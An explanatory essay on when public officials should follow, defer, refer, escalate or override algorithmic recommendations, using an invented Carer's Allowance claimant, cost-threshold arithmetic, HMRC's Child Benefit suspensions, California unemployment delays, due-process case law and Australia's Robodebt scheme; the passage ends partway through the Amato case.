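# Restraint and deferral in AI-supported public administrative decisions

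## Public decisions and the algorithms that advise on them

Public authorities decide, case by case, who receives a benefit, who may build, who owes the state money and whose premises an inspector will visit. Officials increasingly make these decisions with a score, flag or recommendation from an algorithm. Often they can simply act on it. Sometimes it is better, or legally required, to wait for more facts, pass the case to someone with more authority, or leave things as they are. Restraint is the umbrella term for these responses.

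Public bodies commonly use algorithmic tools, although nobody counts the decisions these tools affect. US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of artificial intelligence for 2025, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). About half were in operation or being trialled, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows that Dutch public bodies had published 1,450 descriptions of their algorithms by 5 June 2026, up from 1,034 the previous July. Many of the US and Dutch entries have little to do with decisions about individual cases. In a narrower British count, the legal charity Public Law Project had found 55 tools used in administrative decision-making as of 2025.

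### What an administrative decision is

In an administrative decision, a public body applies the law to a person's case and so changes that person's legal position. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act defines it as a measure by which an authority regulates an individual case under public law, with direct legal effect outside the authority. The country's Federal Administrative Court quotes that definition in its replies to a questionnaire, ACA-Europe's *New elements in the organisation and functioning of the Public Administration* (2026). Dutch law requires a written decision by an administrative authority that contains a legal act under public law. Verboeket and van den Brink (2026) explain in *Netherlands* that it makes no difference whether an official or an automated system produced the decision. Under either definition, a risk score in a file is not yet a decision, because it changes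 nobody's rights until someone, or a program with the power to act, adopts it.

Banks and insurers also use algorithms to make decisions about people, but a public body works under different conditions. It needs a legal power to act, and a court can review its decisions. Lawfulness comes first among the principles in the Council of Europe's handbook *The Administration and You* (2024). The software itself may not need a separate legal power. Dutch law, for example, largely leaves the choice of tool to the authority unless a statute provides otherwise. People affected by a public body's decision usually cannot go elsewhere. A borrower turned down by one bank can try another, but a benefit claimant has only one benefits department.

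These conditions apply to anyone who exercises the power, including private parties. German district chimney sweeps, for example, are private tradespeople, but disputes about the certificates they issue for heating appliances fall under public law, while disputes about how well they clean a chimney are civil matters.

### One case, from flag to appeal

Carer's Allowance is an example of how a case proceeds. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays this benefit to people who spend at least 35 hours a week caring for a disabled person. In 2025–26 it was worth £83.30 a week, and a carer could earn up to £196 a week after tax, National Insurance and certain expenses. A carer who earned even a penny more lost the whole week's allowance. The government-commissioned *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (Sayce, 2025) described the system in detail.

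Ruth, an invented claimant, looks after her mother and takes home £170 a week from a job in a school kitchen. For two weeks out of four, she covers for a colleague and takes home £215 a week. The tax authority, HMRC, holds her employer's pay data and sends DWP an alert, which a DWP algorithm selects for investigation. DWP appears to have overpaid Ruth by two weeks' allowance, £166.60.

Ruth's claim began with an application, but the authority opened this new case itself after a flag, and the next stage is investigation. German law requires authorities to establish the facts themselves, as the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a political foundation, notes in its account of the Administrative Procedure Act. The tax data don't show the decisive fact in Ruth's case, which is that she paid a neighbour £30 to sit with her mother in each of the two busy weeks. The rules let carers deduct the cost of replacement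 care, which brings her earnings for each of those weeks down to £185, below the limit.

Only Ruth knows this, so somebody has to ask her. Under the Council of Europe's non-binding principles, an authority should hear people before taking a decision that affects their rights. If the algorithm cannot accept what they put forward, the authority should give them another way to present it. As Sayce understood it, DWP usually sent a letter with a two-week deadline and took further action if it had no answer within a month, though postal delivery used up part of that time.

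The official must then decide whether Ruth was entitled to the allowance in each of the two weeks and, if she was not, whether to add a £50 civil penalty for failing to report a change. The official decides entitlement by applying the rules to the facts, but has discretion over the penalty because the statute allows one without requiring it. Discretion is a legal power to choose between several lawful outcomes in light of the individual case.

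Ruth then receives a notice, which should give the reasons in plain language and tell her how and by when she can challenge the decision. In most legal systems, a decision has no effect against a person until the authority notifies them of it. She can ask DWP to look at the case again, and she can appeal. If she does neither, the debt goes to a recovery team, which can take the money out of her benefits.

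### Where an algorithm can enter

In this story the algorithm's one job was to choose the file. Dutch authorities also mainly use algorithms to flag a raised risk, for example of fraud, early school leaving or subsiding foundations. In 2018 many of them told researchers that a civil servant always reviews the result before any decision, but this is their own account and doesn't show how thorough the review is. Even when a person makes the decision, selection determines who has to explain herself and whose debt keeps growing unnoticed. Sayce found that DWP's algorithm served mainly to uncover as much overpayment as possible by picking the alerts that looked most "fruitful". Between 2019 and 2024 the department examined only about half of the alerts it received.

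Other systems produce scores. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) draws on eight months spent in a child-welfare agency in the American Midwest that served about 900 families. Its staff worked daily with four algorithms that dealt with matters such as the stability of foster placements and the risk of sex trafficking. A system can go further and recommend an outcome, which in Ruth's case would be recovery plus a penalty. It can also draft the letter to her, and many officials now have tools that can do this. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, more than three quarters of the largest US federal agencies reported in 2025 that they had rolled out a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. Finally, a system can decide alone. The Dutch tax administration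 and student finance agency have so many decisions to make that they let software issue them using fixed rules, without a human in the loop.

An AI system provides decision support when a human official considers its output before deciding, whereas a solely automated decision has no meaningful human involvement. The distinction is hard to enforce. US agencies must apply minimum risk practices to "high-impact" uses of AI, and a use counts as high-impact only if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action. In the 2025 inventory, agencies listed 110 uses that they had at first presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not, often relying on the phrase "principal basis". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to determine whether AI is part of the process at all. Ruth's case supports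 her point. An official who bases a decision on payslips could fairly deny that the flag was the principal basis, even though there would have been no case without it.

### Rules, statistical models and language models

The simplest systems are fixed rules written as software, such as a rule that raises a flag if weekly earnings exceed £196. The same input always gives the same output, and anyone with access to the code can read the rule. However, the data may be wrong, or the rule may not match the law. A mismatch with the law produces the same error in every case it affects.

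Carer's Allowance shows how far such an error can spread, although the faulty rule there was in staff guidance rather than code. The regulations let DWP average earnings that fluctuate. Ruth's average over the four weeks is £192.50, which is under the limit even before any deduction for the neighbour. But DWP's operational guidance left so little room for averaging that staff told Sayce it never, or virtually never, happened. The government has since accepted that guidance in force from April 2015 to September 2025 misstated the law. On 13 April 2026 DWP began reassessing more than 200,000 cases, which may reduce, cancel or refund the debts of around 25,000 carers, according to the ministerial statement *Progress on responding to the recommendations from the Independent Review into overpayments* (UK Parliament, 2026).

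A statistical model uses the features that went together with an outcome in past cases to estimate the probability of that outcome in a new case. If the model is sound, a 70% risk of overpayment means that about seven in ten such claimants were overpaid. It doesn't show whether Ruth is one of them, so doubt about the individual remains even when the model works perfectly. There is also doubt about the model itself, which Saxena and colleagues argue is worse in the public sector because agencies poorly and inconsistently define the outcomes they want to predict, and because the administrative records behind the predictions are often badly collected. A lender can see whether a borrower repaid, but it is much harder to judge whether a foster placement "succeeded", and the family's circumstances may change several times before anyone does.

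Language models, the technology behind chatbots, generate text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Such a model could summarise Ruth's file or draft her notice. Its errors are in the content, such as a payment that appears nowhere in the file or a regulation that does not exist, and they read as fluently as the rest of the text. The same request may produce a different draft the next day. A draft usually includes no measure of its uncertainty, so the official has to check it against the file and the law.

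### Wrong in two directions

The flag on Ruth is a false positive because the system signals an overpayment where there was none. At best she spends an evening looking for receipts, and at worst she repays £166.60 she never owed, plus a £50 penalty.

A false negative is the opposite error. Suppose another carer takes home £215 every week, with no expenses to deduct, and the system raises no flag. At the 2025–26 rate, the debt passes £4,300 within a year, and the carer may not know about it. In 2023–24, DWP identified 3,386 new overpayments of more than £3,000, including 339 above £10,000. A system that raises fewer flags spares people like Ruth but lets debts like these build up.

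A DWP trial in the summer of 2024 gives a rough idea of how often the alerts are right. The department sent over 3,500 text messages to claimants whose earnings had triggered an alert, and identified some 2,500 overpayments, so perhaps three alerts in ten did not lead to an identified overpayment. But DWP was still working under the faulty guidance, so some of the 2,500 may not have been overpayments either. Measuring an algorithm against past decisions repeats any mistakes in those decisions. In DWP's records from those years, a carer with Ruth's pay pattern could easily have counted as a correct hit.

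An official who acts promptly on an accurate flag of a Carer's Allowance overpayment may collect a debt that DWP largely owes back to the carer. About 70% of people who receive Carer's Allowance also claim Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, or another means-tested benefit. DWP reduces Universal Credit by a pound for every pound of Carer's Allowance, so a carer who claims both and was overpaid Carer's Allowance has probably been underpaid Universal Credit. The two computer systems do not exchange this information, and the carer has to ask for the arrears herself.

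### What can happen to a recommendation

The official handling Ruth's case has options besides yes and no, and the system may have referred the case to a person without making a recommendation.

| Response | In Ruth's case |
|---|---|
| Follow | The official records an overpayment of £166.60 and sends the notice. |
| Hold back | The official does not start recovery and leaves Ruth's allowance as it is. |
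| Defer | The official postpones the decision until Ruth has sent her payslips and receipts, or the date for sending them has passed. |
| Refer | The system finds her pay too irregular to classify and passes the case to an official without a recommendation. |
| Escalate | The official passes the file to a specialist in the earnings rules, because the outcome turns on averaging. |
| Override | The official accepts the neighbour's receipts and decides, against the flag, that there was no overpayment. |

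One case can involve several of these. The official might hold back from recovery, defer until the receipts arrive and then override. An override settles the matter in Ruth's favour, but holding back leaves it open, so a later official may take it up again.

Computer scientists call referral "learning to defer", although the system hands the case over rather than waiting. Ordinary English adds a worse confusion, because deferring a decision is nearly the opposite of deferring to somebody. Deferral means postponing the decision until a specified event has happened. Deference to the system means following a recommendation because the system made it. If the official signs Ruth's notice without asking about her expenses, that is deference, and it would be even if the flag had been right.

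Deferral also differs from delay. DWP was not waiting for a hearing or a document when it left alerts unexamined. Nobody had told the carers that there was a question, and DWP kept paying the allowance, which increased what some of them would later owe. DWP has since promised to respond to every alert, and much faster, according to Contact's *Government to reassess Carer’s Allowance overpayments*. To defer Ruth's case properly, the official would have to tell her what is missing, set a date, and decide whether to keep paying her until then. Continuing the payments would increase her debt if the flag is correct, while stopping them would deprive her of money she is legally entitled to if it is wrong.

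## When it is better not to act on a recommendation yet

Suppose DWP's system goes further and recommends suspending Ruth's allowance while the official looks into her earnings. The official doesn't yet know whether DWP is overpaying her, so either suspending the allowance or continuing to pay it could be a mistake. One way to choose is to compare the expected harm of each option, which is the harm it does if it turns out to be a mistake, multiplied by the probability that it is one.

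### From two costs to a threshold

Let p be the probability that DWP is overpaying Ruth. Suspending the payment is a mistake if she is entitled to it, which has probability 1 − p. Suppose the harm from this mistake is 10, because a carer who loses £83.30 a week may fall behind on her rent. Continuing the payment is a mistake if she is not entitled to it. Suppose the harm from that mistake is 2, because DWP can reclaim the money later, although Ruth's debt will have grown. These figures are illustrative, and only their ratio affects the threshold.

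Suspending has an expected cost of 10 × (1 − p), and leaving the payment alone has an expected cost of 2 × p. The two are equal when 10 − 10p = 2p, which gives p = 10/12, or about 0.83. The official should suspend only if p is higher than that. In general, the threshold is the cost of wrongly acting divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of wrongly not acting. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, derive the same formula for a judge deciding whether to jail a defendant or grant bail.

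A recommendation may not be worth following even when it is probably right. Suppose a system recommends suspending payments to 100 claimants, and each recommendation has a 0.7 probability of being right. Suspending them all harms 30 people who are entitled to their money, for a total loss of 300 (10 each). Suspending none of them allows 70 overpayments to continue, for a total loss of 140 (2 each).

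The formula can also be used to infer from an agency's actions how much harm it must have believed each error would do. Between August and October 2025, HMRC suspended Child Benefit for 23,794 claimants before asking them for evidence, because travel data suggested they had left the UK. In an earlier pilot, HMRC had found the claimant ineligible in 61% of enquiries. It took this high rate as support for suspending first, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). At 61%, suspending first is the better choice only if a wrongful suspension does less than about 1.6 times as much harm as a continuing overpayment. In the full rollout, HMRC eventually found 38% ineligible and 59% eligible. At those rates, a wrongful suspension would have to do less than two thirds as much harm as an overpayment.

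Neither rate is exact. HMRC ended the claims of people who did not reply, so those counted as ineligible may include some families who never left. It also allowed people in the rollout to confirm their eligibility by telephone, which probably let some ineligible claimants through. But these errors would have to be very large to bring the rollout's rate close to 0.83.

### Review at a price

The official can also have the case examined more closely before deciding. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for a machine that may decline to classify a case. Engineers call this the "reject option", which means declining to classify the case, not refusing an application. In the simplest version, every error carries a loss of 1 and declining carries a loss of c. The machine should then decline whenever the probability p lies between c and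 1 − c, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out. If c is 0.2, it declines when p is between 0.2 and 0.8.

In Ruth's case the two errors carry different losses, so the band is not centred on 0.5. Suppose a review carries a loss of 0.5 and the reviewer is always right. Review then has a lower expected loss than leaving the payment alone when 0.5 < 2p, or p > 0.25, and a lower expected loss than suspending it when 0.5 < 10 × (1 − p), or p < 0.95. The system should therefore refer every case where p is between 0.25 and 0.95.

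Now let the reviewer be wrong in one case in five, whether or not there is an overpayment. The cost of a review is then its price plus a fifth of the harm that the mistakes would do:

0.5 + 0.2 × [2p + 10 × (1 − p)] = 2.5 − 1.6p

Review has a lower expected loss than leaving the payment alone when 2.5 − 1.6p is less than 2p, which means p is above 0.69. It has a lower expected loss than suspending the payment when 2.5 − 1.6p is less than 10 − 10p, which means p is below 0.89. The range of p in which review is the best of the three options has therefore shrunk from 0.25–0.95 to 0.69–0.89.

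| Probability of overpayment | Leave running | Suspend | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer wrong one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 8.00 | 0.50 | 2.18 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 6.00 | 0.50 | 1.86 |
| 0.71 | 1.42 | 2.90 | 0.50 | 1.36 |
| 0.85 | 1.70 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.14 |
| 0.92 | 1.84 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.03 |
| 0.97 | 1.94 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

Most of the shrinkage is at the lower end. Among 100 claimants with a p of 0.4, 60 are entitled to their money. The reviewer wrongly stops 12 of those 60 payments, which adds 120 to the total harm, and misses eight of the 40 overpayments, which adds 16. The reviews add another 50. The total is 186, against 80 for leaving everyone alone. An agency that sends weak flags to a reviewer as a precaution can therefore more than double the harm, because each referral gives the reviewer a chance to stop a valid payment.

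The kind of mistake a reviewer makes also matters. If the reviewer missed one overpayment in five but never stopped a valid payment, the band would run from 0.31 to 0.91, almost as wide as with a perfect reviewer. If the reviewer made both kinds of mistake more than 35% of the time, there would be no band, and the official would do better to decide without a review. An agency needs to know how often its reviewers make each kind of mistake before it can decide which cases to refer to them. The burden of a review also grows when cases have to queue.

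### When the probability is wrong

These thresholds hold only if p is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often overpayments actually occur. DWP's text-message trial suggests a p of about 0.71 for its earnings alerts. That is just inside the narrower band, so a fallible reviewer is worth consulting. But if one in ten of the overpayments identified existed only because of DWP's faulty guidance, p falls to 0.64, and leaving the payment alone has the lowest expected loss.

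According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class of case. New thresholds don't help much if the world has changed since the probabilities were estimated. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) tested systems that hold back when their confidence is low. This worked well when the only problem was that the systems had few observations of a case. When film-raters' tastes had shifted over time, holding back based on the number of past observations worked no better than holding back at random.

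HMRC changed its process in a similar way. The pilot looked at absences in the previous 12 months, while the rollout covered five years. HMRC noticed this difference only after the rollout had begun. It had also dropped a check of payroll records. The 61% figure therefore applied to claimants selected by a method HMRC no longer used.

### What new information is worth

The value of information is how much it reduces the expected harm of the best choice. At a p of 0.71, the best choice without a review is to leave the payment running, with an expected harm of 1.42. A perfect reviewer would remove that harm, so the information is worth 1.42. A reviewer who errs one time in five would leave an expected harm of 0.86, so that review is worth 0.56, barely more than its price of 0.5.

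Information is worth nothing if no answer could change the decision. When p is 0.5, the fallible reviewer will report an overpayment for 50 claimants in 100 and be right about 40 of them. A reported overpayment therefore raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, which is still below the 0.83 threshold for acting. The official should leave the payment alone whatever the reviewer finds, so even a free review would be useless.

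*Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* makes the same point about medical tests, which are useful only if the result is likely to affect treatment. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes a medical version of the referral band, bounded by two thresholds that depend on the test's accuracy. A doctor neither tests nor treats below the lower threshold, and treats without testing above the upper one.

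The payroll check that HMRC dropped took little work and often changed the decision. In the pilot, experienced staff looked for signs that a claimant still had a job in the UK, and removed 12% of the matches before anyone lost a payment. HMRC had only temporary staff for the rollout, judged the check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. After training them that autumn to do a simpler version, it automatically reinstated 5,327 payments by the middle of November. A few of these claimants may have been ineligible, because the simpler check was less rigorous, but when HMRC stopped the payments it probably already had evidence that most of them had jobs in the UK.

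### Actions that cannot be undone

Waiting has extra value when an action can't be undone. Suppose a public landlord's system gives a probability of 0.9 that a tenant has moved away and sublet the flat. Records that will settle the question are due in a month. If the system is right, each month of waiting keeps a family on the housing list out of the flat, a harm of 2. If it is wrong, eviction does the tenant a harm of 10 a month on the same scale.

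If the landlord could reverse the eviction as soon as the records arrived, the expected harm would be 0.1 × 10 = 1 from acting now and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from waiting, so the landlord should act. But someone else will be living in the flat by then. If the harm lasts a year, the expected harm from acting now rises to 0.1 × 120 = 12, while the expected harm from waiting is still 1.8. The landlord should then wait, even though the probability and the monthly harm haven't changed.

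Now suppose no records will ever arrive. Evicting costs 12, and leaving the tenant there for the year costs 0.9 × 24 = 21.6, so eviction is cheaper even though it is irreversible. Irreversibility justifies waiting only if the landlord can learn something in the meantime. In the version with records, waiting saves 10.2 compared with the better immediate choice. Economists call such a saving quasi-option value, and the OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* explains that delay gains nothing if it cannot reduce the uncertainty.

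The idea comes from Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and from Claude Henry's work of the same year. Their problem was whether to build on wild land when nobody yet knew how valuable the land would prove. Conventional analysis replaced the unknown future values with their averages and chose at once. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the difference that waiting makes. If B is the future benefit of building and N is the future benefit of not building, then

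option value = E[max(B, N)] − max(E[B], E[N])

where E means the expected value. The first term is the result of waiting, learning B and N, and then taking the larger. The second is the result of choosing now on the averages. The difference can never be negative, and it doesn't depend on any dislike of risk. It is still only one side of the account. The official also has to subtract what the waiting itself costs, which was 1.8 in the landlord's case.

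If DWP suspends Ruth's benefit, it can pay her the arrears later, but that may not repair the harm done while she was without the money. A critic quoted in The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* said that even a short suspension could lead a poor household to missed rent, debt or food banks. The suspension is close to reversible for a carer with savings, but if Ruth has none and is already behind with her rent, it could lead to an eviction.

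### When holding back does the harm

If the official waits, Ruth keeps her allowance. But someone newly applying for a benefit, with no income, gets nothing in the meantime, so until the money arrives the delay has the same effect as a refusal.

Delayed payments can cause serious hardship, as they did in California's unemployment insurance program. The average benefit was about $330 a week in 2022, so a worker who waited eight weeks went without $2,640 while rent was due. The state delayed payments to roughly 5 million workers during the pandemic, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022). Even in normal times, 15% to 20% of applicants faced delays. The office, which advises the state legislature, recommended making the first payment based on wage data the state already held and recalculating afterwards.

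Paying first carries a risk of fraud. During the pandemic, a temporary federal programme paid benefits without the basic safeguards of the state scheme, and the state administration later suspected $18.7 billion of fraud in such federally funded benefits. The office's proposal is safer because the department would already have a record of the applicant's wages.

When an agency considers withholding a payment, what the person has to live on in the meantime is a better guide to the harm than whether the payment is new or already being made. Someone who already receives a benefit has probably signed a lease or arranged childcare because they expected it to continue, so a sudden stop can do more damage than an equally long wait for a first payment. But an applicant with no income may be worse off than a recipient who loses one benefit of several. If wrongly withholding a payment does 10 units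 of harm and wrongly making one does 2, for applicants and recipients alike, the agency should pay either of them unless the probability of ineligibility is above 0.83.

Giving people a short warning before stopping their existing payments often costs little. California stopped 1.1 million claims flagged as potentially fraudulent without first telling the claimants. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2022) recorded in a September paper that more than 600,000 people with legitimate claims later unfroze their accounts, after weeks of missed payments. The state could have warned them and allowed three weeks to verify their identity, according to a report covered by the television station ABC10. HMRC has given Child Benefit claimants a month's warning since March 2026. If it had done so during the rollout, it would have paid ineligible claimants about £1 million more, assuming one child each and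 the 2026–27 rate of £27.05 a week. HMRC would have struggled to recover some of that from people abroad, but it estimated the rollout's gross savings at £60 million.

Child protection is harder, because both mistakes may be permanent. A child left in a dangerous home may die there. Separation also does lasting damage, sometimes more than staying would have done, as *The Harm of Child Removal* argues in its criticism of US practice. The OECD describes a similar problem in climate policy, where acting commits unrecoverable money and waiting allows irreversible warming. In such cases, option value favours steps that keep both possibilities open, such as an order barring a violent partner from the home while the agency investigates.

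In *Nicholson v. Scoppetta* (2004), the New York Court of Appeals rejected any blanket presumption in favour of removing children whose mothers were victims of domestic violence. It held that a judge must ask whether reasonable efforts could reduce the danger without removal, and must balance the risk to the child against the harm that removal might cause. New York law still allows an agency to remove a child without a court order in an emergency, since a child in grave and immediate danger can't wait for better evidence.

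### Who sets the costs

Agencies rarely write down figures like 10 and 2, but their procedures imply them. HMRC staff dropped the payroll check at a working-level workshop in May 2025, largely because of staffing. The National Audit Office reported that nobody had properly considered how much risk HMRC was willing to accept. HMRC's equality assessment had described the effect on eligible families as a "small additional administrational burden". Its forecast return of £14 for every £1 spent counted the fraud and error prevented and the cost of the work, but not the harm of a wrongful suspension, which HMRC in effect treated as zero.

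Parliament questioned these priorities only afterwards. The Treasury Committee called HMRC's approach cavalier in November 2025, according to the Public Accounts Committee's page announcing its own inquiry, *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026).

Funding can also affect how an agency weighs wrongful denials against wrongful payments. California's employers pay for unemployment insurance through a tax that rises when their former workers claim, and federal overseers press the state to avoid errors. The Legislative Analyst's Office argued that this led the department to put preventing fraud and limiting business costs ahead of paying eligible people. Appeals overturned more than half of its denials, against less than a quarter in the rest of the country. During the pandemic the department set its fraud filters "on the high end", its director said in an interview carried by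 the Santa Monica Daily Press. In choosing that setting, the department was deciding how many legitimate claimants to stop, even though the choice looked technical.

Individual officials also weigh the consequences for themselves. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a person who wrongly departs from a recommendation suffers an extra penalty, such as an audit or blame. Suppose an official expects a penalty of 3 for ignoring a recommendation to suspend and so missing an overpayment. The threshold for suspending then falls from 10/12 to 10/15, or from 0.83 to 0.67. The official will now suspend some people whose payments should continue according to the agency's own figures.

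Patients often have a say in a doctor's threshold, since they bear the harm of both mistakes and can say which they fear more. In public administration, the harms often fall on different people. Ruth bears most of the harm from a wrongful suspension, while public funds cover much of the cost of an overpayment. If DWP alone decides how to weigh these harms, it is judging how much its own savings matter compared with her hardship. Algorithms can add to this imbalance. Saxena and colleagues report concerns that risk tools in child welfare are designed only to minimise risk, not to improve children's lives, so the score may leave out the benefits of staying with a family.

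### Whether rights can be costs

Suppose a child-welfare agency decides that leaving a child in danger is four times as bad as removing a child who was safe. The formula then gives a removal threshold of 1/(1 + 4), or a 0.2 probability of danger. Among children exactly at that threshold, four in five removals would break up a family where the child was safe. Someone could accept the ratio and still find this intolerable, because they believe that reducing total harm across many families does not justify the state in taking a child from any one of them.

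Legal rights limit how far a decision can rest on weighing harms. In New York, a finding of neglect requires evidence that neglect is more likely than not, however the harms of acting and waiting compare. The danger to the child must also be near or impending, not merely possible.

On the other hand, the same court told judges to balance one harm against another, and it is hard to see how they could do that without some sense of how serious each harm is. An agency that refuses to put a figure on the harm of a wrongful suspension will still suspend people at some level of probability. That level implies a figure, and stating it at least lets other people object to it.

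Officials can consider both rights and costs if they put rights first. If the law entitles Ruth to a hearing before DWP suspends her allowance, the official may not skip it, even if p is 0.95. The official can then use costs to choose among the lawful options, such as how long to wait for her receipts.

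## Deciding before the facts are in

DWP's text-message trial put the chance that an earnings alert points to an overpayment at about 0.71. Even if a better model could raise that to 0.95 for carers with Ruth's pay pattern, the official still wouldn't know whether Ruth paid her neighbour, and her entitlement depends on it. More data can reduce doubt about a prediction, but somebody would still have to ask Ruth or find the receipt to establish whether she paid.

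Calibration concerns how sure a model should be, given the information it has. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) separates this from the earlier question of whether there is enough information to answer at all.

The flag would look the same whether or not Ruth had paid her neighbour, whereas a receipt probably wouldn't exist if she hadn't. This difference matters even if all proof is a matter of probability and 0.95 is far above the standard civil courts use in many countries, which is that a fact is more likely than not. If DWP sends debt notices to 100 carers at 0.95, about five will be wrong, and nothing in the files will show which five. Asking all 100 for receipts would identify most of them.

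### The duty to investigate

Legal systems differ on how thoroughly an authority must investigate the facts. In Germany, the authority must establish them itself. Since 2017, the Administrative Procedure Act has also required an authority that issues automated decisions to consider relevant facts that the person supplies and the automated process would not have found, such as Ruth's payments to her neighbour.

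In *Kerr v Department for Social Development* (2004), a social security case from Northern Ireland, the House of Lords divided the work of gathering the facts between the claimant and the department. The department must ask the questions, because it knows which ones matter, and the claimant must answer as far as they can. The department must also take steps to trace any information that it can get and the claimant can't.

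Australian law imposes no general duty to inquire. In *Minister for Immigration and Citizenship v SZIAI* (2009), the High Court accepted only that a tribunal may fail in its task if it does not make an obvious inquiry about a critical fact that it could easily establish. But the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) points out that administrative law applies in the same way whether a person or a computer makes the decision.

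### Who loses if nobody can find out

When an authority investigates properly and still can't establish a fact, the burden of proof determines who loses. In an ordinary lawsuit, the burden usually falls on the person making the claim. But an official deciding a benefit case has no opponent, so who bears the burden depends on what the official is deciding.

The same doubt can lead to opposite results, depending on the question a tribunal has to decide. An Australian judge, Woodward, explained this in *McDonald v Director-General of Social Security* (1984), which concerned a pension for people permanently unable to work. Suppose a tribunal can't tell whether a pensioner is still incapacitated. If it is deciding whether to cancel the pension because circumstances have changed, it is not satisfied that it should, so the pension continues. If it is deciding whether the person ever qualified for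 the pension, it is not satisfied that they did, so the pensioner loses the case.

An official can therefore go wrong by misdescribing the decision. DWP has already accepted Ruth's claim and now says that she owes it £166.60. "Ruth has not shown that she was entitled" would be a good reason to turn down a new application, but an official could mistake it for a reason to recover money from her.

Even an authority that bears the burden of proof doesn't have to produce all the evidence itself. Lawyers distinguish the legal burden, which decides who loses if doubt remains at the end, from the evidential burden, the need to produce some evidence on a point. The evidential burden can shift to the only person who holds the relevant documents. DWP could reasonably expect Ruth to produce the neighbour's receipts, provided it has told her they matter.

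### A hearing before the decision

In the United States, the Constitution's guarantee of due process requires government to give people some kind of hearing when it takes away a benefit to which the law entitles them. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must hold an evidentiary hearing before it stops welfare payments. Six years later, *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) asked whether the same was true of disability benefits. The Court set out three factors, which remain the general federal test of how much process is due:

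1. the private interest that the official action will affect;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the money and work that additional safeguards would require.

The Court ruled against George Eldridge, reasoning that disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need, that the decision relied largely on medical reports, and that he could recover the missed payments if he won a later hearing. But before stopping his payments, the agency had sent him a questionnaire, told him its provisional conclusion and reasons, and let him reply in writing. *Mathews* allows an agency to postpone the full hearing, but it doesn't support acting against someone who doesn't know there is a case against them.

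Weighing the factors is like calculating the value of new information. Suppose a wrongful suspension does 10 units of harm, and writing to claimants first would cut the share of wrongful suspensions from 29% to 9%. The letter would prevent an average of 0.2 × 10 = 2 units of harm per case. If the postage, staff time and extra weeks of payment cost 0.5 units, the agency should write. The Court used no such figures, and it distrusted bare statistics. The parties had proposed error rates from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on whether they counted all decisions or only appealed ones.

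Jerry Mashaw, an American legal scholar, objected in 1976 that under this approach, a hearing matters only for the errors it prevents. People may also be owed a hearing because it treats them with respect, even if it doesn't change the decision. On that view, an agency with a near-perfect model would still have to hear from Ruth before taking her money.

In Germany, an authority must normally let people comment on the relevant facts before it interferes with their rights. Surprisingly, the Administrative Procedure Act lets it skip this step when it issues decisions by automated means. The authority's duty to consider the information people supply is then less useful, because they may not know that there is anything to supply.

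### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government raised debts against current and former benefit recipients through a partly automated programme that became known as Robodebt. Entitlement depended on what a person earned each fortnight. The tax office held income totals for longer periods, often a whole year, so the programme divided each total evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as the person's actual fortnightly income.

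For example, a hypothetical student named Leo works in a café all year. For the first 13 fortnights he works full time, earns $1,600 a fortnight and claims nothing. Then he starts a course, cuts his hours and earns $200 a fortnight for the other 13. The benefit is $500 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $400. Leo reports his $200 correctly and receives the full $500.

His annual income is 13 × $1,600 + 13 × $200 = $23,400, which averages $900 a fortnight. At $900 he would be entitled to only $500 − 0.5 × ($900 − $400) = $250. The calculation therefore shows an overpayment of $250 in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of $3,250, although he owes nothing.

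Averaging can also miss a real debt. Suppose Mia is on the same benefit all year, alternates between earning nothing one fortnight and $800 the next, and never reports her earnings. She is overpaid by $200 each fortnight she earns $800. Her average is $400, which doesn't reduce the benefit, so averaging shows no debt. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings, and few recipients had them, according to Professor Whiteford's analysis for a later inquiry, covered in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

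Deanna Amato's case shows how the programme turned an average into a debt. Both sides accepted the events set out in the Australian Government Solicitor's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019). She had worked in a café, begun a full-time course in February 2012 and received Austudy, a student benefit. In August 2017 the department obtained her tax data for 2011–12, which showed earnings of $24,811 over 366 days, an average of $67.79 a day or $949.05 a fortnight. The department compared this average with the earnings she had reported at the time and found a discrepancy.

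The department wrote to a former benefit recipient at an address she had left in 2014. She had stopped receiving benefits by the time she moved, so she had no duty to tell the department her new address. One letter came back. On 27 February 2018 a compliance officer made a provisional calculation and left her a telephone message. The officer left another the next morning and, less than an hour later, decided that she owed $2,924.28. The department added a penalty of $291.10.

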